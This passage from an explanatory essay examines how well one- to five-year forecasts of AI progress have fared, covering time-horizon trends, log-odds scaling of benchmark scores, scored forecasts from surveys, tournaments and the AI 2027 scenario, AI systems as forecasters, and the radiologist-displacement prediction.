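The fastest trend gives a time horizon nearly five times as long as the slowest after one year, and 22 times as long after two years. The interval for the starting point covers a 13-fold range. So uncertainty about what today's systems can do matters more than the choice of trend for the one-year forecast, but less for the two-year forecast.

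### Why benchmark scores need a different scale

Unlike a time horizon, which can keep doubling, a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so forecasters do better to extend the trend in the score's log-odds. If a system solves a share *p* of the questions, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Scores of 20%, 50% and 80% have log-odds of −1.39, 0 and +1.39.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Step in log-odds |
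|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.8 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.8 |

A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in a year should expect a score of 10% to rise to nearly 20% in the next year at the same pace, not to 12%. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he did not appreciate this.

METR's method shows why steady progress produces this pattern. It fits a logistic curve on which the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. The tasks a system completes 80% of the time are about one-fifth as long as those it completes 50% of the time. That is 2.3 halvings, over which the log-odds rise by 1.39. Each doubling of a system's time horizon therefore adds about 0.6 to its log-odds on any given task. A system that starts at 10% would reach 17%, 27%, 40% and 55% after successive doublings. Progress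 in the percentage speeds up at first, then slows near the top, although the system improves steadily.

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Extending this trend in percentage points gives 92% after another 14 months and an impossible 115% after 21. Extending it in log-odds gives 87% and 95%.

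The scale is least reliable for scores near 0% and 100%. On a test of 50 questions, one lucky answer can raise a score from 2% to 4%, which appears on the scale as the same amount of progress as going from 33% to 50%. Near 100%, a few faulty questions can keep every system from a perfect score.

### The choice in early 2025

Kwa and colleagues noticed that the best models of 2024 and early 2025 were above the long-run trend line, but they could not easily distinguish the gap from noise. They also had a plausible explanation for it, which was that developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. That could keep progress fast, or it could be a one-time gain that would soon run out.

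AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* shows how much the forecast depends on which trend is extended. The older trend reaches a one-month time horizon in 2030, and the faster one reaches it in 2027. Both projections start from 50 minutes in early 2025, and the faster one uses a doubling time rounded to four months.

| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
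|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 9 hours | 53 hours | 6 |
| 5 years | 320 hours | 27,000 hours | 86 |

Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the two trends. For one year ahead, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 4.3 hours, a factor of 1.6 from either trend. This limits the error from choosing the wrong trend, but the resulting best guess matches neither trend, and progress followed the faster one. A probability forecast can express the uncertainty better, for instance by giving each trend half the weight and widening the interval to cover both.

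### How far to extend a trend

Daniel Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is to extend a trend as far forward as its data reaches back. In early 2025, METR's trend had six years of data, so the rule would have allowed forecasts to about 2031. The faster trend had little more than a year of data, so it could have been extended only to about the middle of 2026, which is too early to forecast a one-month time horizon in 2027 from that trend alone. The rule would not have helped anyone choose between the trends for 2025, since it allowed both.

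Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the rule some support. When a forecast reaches as many years ahead as the data reach back, future shocks and a misjudged rate contribute equally to the variance. A misjudged rate causes a third of the variance at half that distance and two thirds at twice that distance. The rule therefore marks the point beyond which a misjudged rate contributes more than future shocks, although its share rises gradually.

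However, forecasts at the rule's limit, where *t* = *m*, have smaller errors relative to their length when they use more years of data. The typical error is the square root of 2*m* times the size of a typical yearly shock. If that shock equals six months of progress, a two-year forecast from two years of data has an error of about one year, or 50%, while a six-year forecast from six years of data has an error of about 1.7 years, or 29%. The formula also assumes a constant average rate of progress, an assumption that forecasters doubted in 2025.

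### Correcting for what is already known

A fitted trend already includes the usual growth in computing power and supply of new ideas. A forecaster who adds extra progress because companies are buying more chips may count the same growth twice. Corrections to the trend should cover only what will differ from the past.

Models in training are useful evidence because companies often finish a model months before releasing it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, including results from three unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR said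 its figure was higher because it included the unreleased models.

If the higher speed lasts, a trend fitted to the whole period since early 2024 will underestimate progress in 2027. Most forecasters cannot correct for this with much confidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work.

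To account for limits on chips and money, a forecaster can use the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If computing power grows at three quarters of its old rate, time horizons that doubled every four months will double every 5.3 months. This correction matters less at short range because companies plan much of their spending in advance. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections starts only around 2028, so it hardly changes a forecast for 2027.

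Forecasters also have to ask whether anything will block progress. METR found no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion.

### What a short range offers

A forecaster looking one year ahead can examine the companies and training methods that will probably produce the best systems, but those companies and methods may all be irrelevant in twenty years.

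The measure will probably still exist too, so the forecaster can write a question that anyone can check, such as whether METR will publish a 50% time horizon above 40 hours for a public model before 2028. The question should name the version of the test and say how it will be resolved if METR stops publishing.

Forecasters also get feedback in time to use it. In the early-2025 example, the two trends differ by a factor of 1.6 after six months and 2.4 after a year. METR's interval for a single model typically extended about a factor of two in each direction, so results from several new models within a year could show which trend was closer. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected both his halfway forecasts and his use of percentages, and he says his forecasts became more accurate. He still had a year to revise his expectations for the end of 2026.

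### Where the method breaks down

Sudden jumps in AI progress disrupt short-range forecasts most. If a capability has been doubling every four months and a new training method adds two doublings at once, a forecast based on the old trend is eight months behind. Eight months is two thirds of a one-year forecast period but only about 3% of a twenty-year one.

The test itself can make progress look like it has sped up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the faster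 growth. It cannot explain all of it, because growth was also fast above 30 minutes. On METR's new test, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling about every four months.

METR's test can measure time horizons only up to 16 hours, which is a growing problem. If horizons double every 89 days, they rise from 12 hours to 16 in about five weeks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said that one correction could lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

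The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than their levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A consistent error in those times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

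A short-range forecast fails most seriously when its measure stops tracking the ability people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay, estimates that time horizons at 80% success are 33 to 41 times as long on benchmarks as in real work inside OpenAI and Google. Part of the gap may come from whose working times are used to set task lengths. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, and METR times its tasks with people who lack that kind of background knowledge.

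A constant gap would push back the forecast dates for real work without changing the growth rate. A 35-fold gap would delay them by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. But according to the essay, the gap is widening, in which case the benchmark trend also overstates the growth rate for real work.

OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. From March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A straight line in log-odds through each month's two results puts the 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. By the same method, the 80% time horizon hardly rose, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each line rests on only two points, and the 80% estimates lie far below the task lengths OpenAI reported. Still, the calculation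 shows how AI can quickly get better at sometimes finishing long tasks while barely improving at finishing short ones reliably.

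## How forecasts one to five years ahead turned out

Enough AI forecasts made one to five years ahead have reached their target dates for researchers to score them. Their accuracy varies widely, even among forecasts for the same year, and depends heavily on who made them.

### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the answers. The 421 forecasters came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, compared with a median of 2042 in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers.

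They forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the gain they expected divided by the gain that occurred. Gains are in log-odds for the four benchmarks scored as percentages and in points for RE-Bench, on which human experts score 1.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Actual, end of 2025 | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
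| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| Cybench (hacking competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 2.1 |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, but predicted too little progress on two and too much on one. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen forecasters and suggests two reasons for the miss on Cybench. Some forecasters did not extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because doing so would bring more scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters correctly argued that companies train their models specifically for the test, but the score rose only half as far as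 they expected.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test of its o3 model, but Epoch AI resolved the forecasting question with its own tests, which gave o3 only 18.7%. If the forecasters had started from 18.7% and expected the same gain in log-odds, they would have predicted about 33%. They had underestimated the pace of progress, and the high starting score offset that error.

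More than a hundred people per question also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the true value, with a low of 70% for Cybench. This is good calibration, but everyone answering a question was forecasting the same outcome, so there were only five independent tests rather than several hundred.

The forecasters did worse on AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate scaled up to a year) of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% intervals contained that figure. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold in a year, which from the correct starting point gives about $22 billion, still more than a quarter too low.

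Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are a very small sample. Forecasters also erred in the opposite direction, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

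One-year forecasts had gone much worse in 2021. That August, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best score was then about 7%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. Measured in log-odds, they had predicted only a quarter of the gain. Most of the jump came from a single Google model, Minerva.

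In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. By then GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, and a version of it trained to solve mathematics problems step by step had scored 69.6% on MATH. These results fell at the 66th and 41st percentiles of his forecasts. Metaculus users did slightly better than Steinhardt. The MATH result was within the range Hypermind's forecasters expected, but the MMLU result was far outside it. At one point their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing techniques would probably already give about 74%.

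Steinhardt had listed ways models might improve on MATH, such as more training data, larger models and better prompting, and guessed how much each would add. He expected only some of them to happen, but most did. The comparison with Hypermind covers only two benchmarks, but it suggests that a year is short enough for such detailed reasoning to help.

Other one-year forecasts are harder to judge. The State of AI Report, an annual review, includes predictions for the following twelve months. Of 69 predictions, 33 (48%) came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The success rate rises to 57% if each partial success counts as half. As with the science-fiction writers' predictions, nobody knows how often equally bold predictions by other people would have come true. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, collected AI forecasts from his readers and found them overconfident.

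### Up to a year and a half ahead

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made its first forecasts in the second half of 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. According to Todd, AI scored 94% in September 2026.

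As a member of the panel, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025. If Todd made this forecast when he joined the panel in August 2025, he predicted a 16-month wait for a score of 32%, and the actual wait was at most four months, so the wait ratio was at least 4.

Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was also lower than the median forecast for the end of 2025 that AI Digest's forecasters had made more than half a year earlier. Todd describes his panel forecasts as rushed, and he thought progress might return to its slower long-run trend. The lower scores from Epoch AI's own tests may also have made progress look slower than it had at the start of the year.

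The panel's other forecasts were mostly too slow as well:

- Todd expected a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI scored 53% by the end of 2025, and most other forecasters had been lower than Todd.
- Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked likely in October.
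- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It passed $100 billion in July.

Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, since he predicted $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026. By his count, the outcomes of three of his formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and two forecasts missed because they predicted much slower progress than occurred.

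### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI 2027 scenario from April 2025 also contained dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue and computing power. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated the pace of actual progress relative to each prediction. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it took twice as long. This is the same measure as the wait ratio.

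They put the overall pace at about 0.65, so the scenario had been too fast. Individual items varied:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score reaching 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a valuation that the scenario had placed in June.
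- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The mean across all the individual predictions is 0.75 and the median is 0.84, but Lifland and Kokotajlo think it is better to average within each category first. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Lifland and Kokotajlo revised their estimate to about 0.75 in July 2026 and to between 0.7 and 0.9 in August.

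The scenario describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. If progress ran at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this transition would start 32 months after publication, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. At 0.7 to 0.9 times the scenario's pace, it would start between about March and October 2027.

In November 2026, AI's estimated effect on the pace of AI progress moved ahead of the scenario. METR had found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. Their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect AI that can replace a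 company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their new forecast relies on METR's partly redacted evidence, which few people can check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, called for much more concrete evidence. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on real research tasks to argue the opposite, that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario predicted. Whether AI 2027 was too fast or too slow therefore depends on whether the comparison uses revenue, benchmarks, real work or estimates of AI's contribution to research.

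### Three years ahead

The best-designed test of three-year forecasts comes from the same tournament in which superforecasters badly underestimated spending on AI training. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the official report, describes 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made forecasts between June and October 2022. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects from AI benchmarks to nuclear weapons and renewable energy.

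The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
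| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is the leading contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Multiplying the probabilities in each column implies that the experts thought the four results together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters did. This assumes that the outcomes were independent, but better language models caused all of them. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4.

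Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. So the forecasters did not underestimate technological progress in general. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on climate technology.

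Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend rule.

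### Five years ahead

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which described each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

The essay predicted growing excitement about chatbots in 2023, with enough revenue to cover training costs of over $100 million. It predicted that the United States would restrict chip sales to China in 2024, but the restrictions came in 2022. It expected developers in 2025 to shift from building bigger models to letting models work longer before answering, in groups that Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies" and that resemble today's teams of AI agents. It expected AI assistants to become common in 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate that hundreds of millions of people would use chatbots regularly was too low.

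Other parts were wrong:

- It had the chip shortage easing in 2024 as new factories opened. The shortage got worse, and the factories were late.
- It described a flood of AI propaganda that split the internet into separate systems for different political groups. Kokotajlo says he basically missed this one, though he is unsure how much hidden influence AI has.
- It had developers create agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy. Agents did arrive, but developers trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.

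The last error shows that a forecaster can predict the right date but the wrong mechanism. Kokotajlo forecast by asking what the obvious next step was after each technology, and he says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

The essay gave few numbers and no probabilities for most events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. People also singled it out after it had turned out well, and a fair test would include the many other essays from 2021 that described the world of 2026. Even so, it is hard to explain so many correct details by chance, because they describe a sequence of technical changes that few people expected.

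### Superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The tournament results for AI agree with the first part of this ranking. The difference is smaller on the expert panel, where Murphy and colleagues found that the 60 or so superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists hardly differed from one another.

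Superforecasters may give low numbers on AI for several reasons. They usually start from a base rate, which is hard to choose for AI. They have also learned to expect little change. The strong results of the no-change rule suggest that this habit works for most questions, but it fails on a benchmark where scores can rise from 7% to 50% in a year.

Some forecasters also lacked information. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. Minerva scored 50% at about the time they were answering, but many seem not to have known. They raised their forecasts in the later round, but not by enough. AI specialists hear this kind of news before other people do, unlike news about wars and elections, which reaches everyone at once.

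Company leaders look better or worse depending on which of their forecasts people count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and judged four wrong. Three of the four came from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
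- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most. Some of them may also have missed by only a short time. By May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic, so Amodei's forecast may have been only months early for that company, though it was further off for programmers in general. Whether Altman's prediction came true depends on what counts as joining the workforce.

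AI company leaders know about unreleased models and have already planned their spending for the next year or so, which should make their short-range forecasts more accurate. They also raise money by promising progress. Either could explain why they predict human-level AI sooner than other people do. Most of their predicted dates fall between 2026 and 2029, so it is too early to tell which matters more.

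### Is there an anomaly?

Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. He also reports that some experts see no problem.

The best argument that the misses are not an anomaly is that they are not independent. Suppose a calibrated superforecaster gives a 10% chance that language models will improve very quickly over three years, and almost no chance of high scores if they don't. If the models do improve quickly, the forecaster will be wrong about MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad at once. These would look like four serious failures, but they would all result from one event to which the forecaster had given a 10% chance.

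This argument becomes weaker as surprises accumulate in different periods. If forecasters give a 10% chance to the outcome that occurs in each of three independent periods, the chance of all three surprises is one in a thousand. Superforecasters underestimated how far AI benchmark scores would rise by 2025 and revenue by mid-2026, and top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026. But these surprises are not independent, because the periods overlap and the forecasts all depend on the same belief about the pace of AI. Critics also list failures more readily than successes.

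The evidence for an anomaly is strong only for general forecasters. Steinhardt and Metaculus forecast the 2023 benchmarks well, and the AI Digest's respondents forecast the 2025 benchmarks fairly well, with one overestimate and one underestimate. So people who followed AI closely and made careful numerical forecasts could be accurate one year ahead. Following AI closely didn't always help, though, since the expert panel included leading AI scientists and still greatly underestimated progress in mathematics.

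### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now answer general forecasting questions about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters on its benchmark, which combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from public data. The best system, from Cassi AI, uses several models to break a question into smaller ones, search for news and combine their forecasts. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

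The human scores date from 2024, and the institute adjusts for people and AI having answered different questions. Hatch objects to claims of parity on both grounds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. He has an interest in the outcome because he is from Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, but the institute itself acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable as the human scores age.

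Contests in which people and AI answer the same questions avoid this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional Metaculus forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The people were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier they had been ahead by 20 points. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September.

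Most questions in these contests resolve within months and do not concern AI. This matters because skill at short-range geopolitical questions did not help superforecasters much with AI. Alexander reports that AI systems that make forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. They may have done so because they learn from text written before the latest models existed, and from human forecasters who also underestimated it.

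AI systems could eventually have an advantage in longer-range forecasting because developers can rerun them on old questions. The Hindustan Times describes start-ups doing this to test how changes to a system's instructions would have altered its forecasts.

### Whose long-range views to trust

If people who forecast well a year ahead tended to agree about 2050, their record would be a reason to trust their shared view. Two of the studies tested whether they do.

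In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people who expected HLMI later. Higher scores are better, and scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

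The 2022 tournament had the same result over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. There may be a real connection that 38 questions were too few to detect, especially as few of them were about AI.

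Benchmark forecasts are probably only weakly connected to AGI forecasts, because people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether high benchmark scores mean AGI is close, and next year's score on any benchmark cannot settle that.

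Even when long-range views imply different short-range forecasts, the difference is often too small for the result to favour either view by much. Suppose one person predicts a score of 45% next year and expects HLMI in 2030, while another predicts 35% and expects it in 2060. Both think their prediction could easily be off by 12 points. If the score is 40.7%, the result favours the first person by odds of only 1.05 to 1.

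Cotra finished third of 421 participants in the AI Digest survey, although her 2020 biological anchors forecast had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She may have learned from that error before the survey.

Questions on which forecasters disagree more sharply would be better evidence. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

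Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is some evidence for his later views, because it looked five years ahead and described changes that most people did not expect. He told Collier that the weight it should carry was "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He points out that AI 2027 covers fewer years than the essay but more technological change, including AI that improves itself. A forecaster who correctly predicted the step from chatbots to agents has not yet shown that they can predict the step to self-improving AI.

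### Accuracy by horizon

These studies don't clearly show how accuracy changes between one year and five, because different people answered different questions at each horizon. The largest one-year miss, on MATH, was much worse than many of the misses on longer-range forecasts. Forecasters' knowledge of AI and the arrival of a single strong model seem to have affected accuracy more than an extra year or two did.

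Benchmarks also make longer forecasts look easier than they are. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for 2026 and 97% for 2030. The first forecast was 62 points too low by September 2026. The second will probably be almost exactly right, because scores cannot exceed 100% and many different rates of progress lead to nearly the same score by 2030. His error is visible in the date when AI passed 90% but won't be in the 2030 score.

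| Horizon | Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Direction of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Hypermind: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey: Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
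| 1 year | AI Digest survey: revenue of three companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Up to 16 months | AI 2027: measures of progress up to August 2026 | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.7 to 0.9 | Too fast |
| About 16 months | Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| 3 years | Superforecasters: olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| 3 years | Subject experts: olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened | Too slow |
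| 5 years | Kokotajlo: AI assistants common in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| 5 years | Kokotajlo: AI propaganda divides the internet by 2026 | Yes | No | Too fast |
| About 5 years | Expert panel: FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |

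## Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and the economy

A forecast that AI will replace a profession or speed up economic growth depends on what AI can do and also on what people do with it. Several steps lie between an ability and its effects:

- **Reliability:** the system has to work in ordinary conditions as well as on a test.
- **Cost:** it has to be cheaper than the people it would replace, after counting equipment, supervision and mistakes.
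- **Regulation:** authorities and insurers have to allow it.
- **Reorganised work:** employers have to rearrange jobs around it, because most jobs combine several tasks.
- **Demand:** a cheaper service attracts more customers, which can keep people employed even when each of them gets more done.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or at most ten. Gans, an economist who was in the room, points out that the prediction about reading scans was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice about training also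 depended on how hospitals work.

The number of radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of practising radiologists rose 12% between 2010 and 2022, only slightly faster than the population. Radiologists' average salary reached $571,000 in 2025.

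In an interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton gave two reasons why his forecast was wrong. He had not expected cheaper interpretation to lead to so many more scans, and he had misunderstood the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who interpreted scans all day and never talked to patients. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and says he was "way early".

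He was partly right about what AI would be able to do. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model, CheXNet, that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans were not in the model's training data.

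Regulation and insurance slowed adoption further. American regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, many malpractice insurers refuse to cover it, and Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. This figure allows a rough estimate of how much demand would have to grow to offset the time AI saves. If the rest of radiologists' work grows in proportion to the number of scans, and AI halves the time it takes to interpret a scan, hospitals would need 18% less radiologist time per scan, so a 22% rise in scans would keep the same number of radiologists busy. If AI did all the interpreting, scans would have to rise by 56%.

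Increases of this size have happened. Radiology caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025. After hospitals replaced film with digital images, the number of scans per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage also raise demand, so cheaper interpretation of scans does not explain all the growth.

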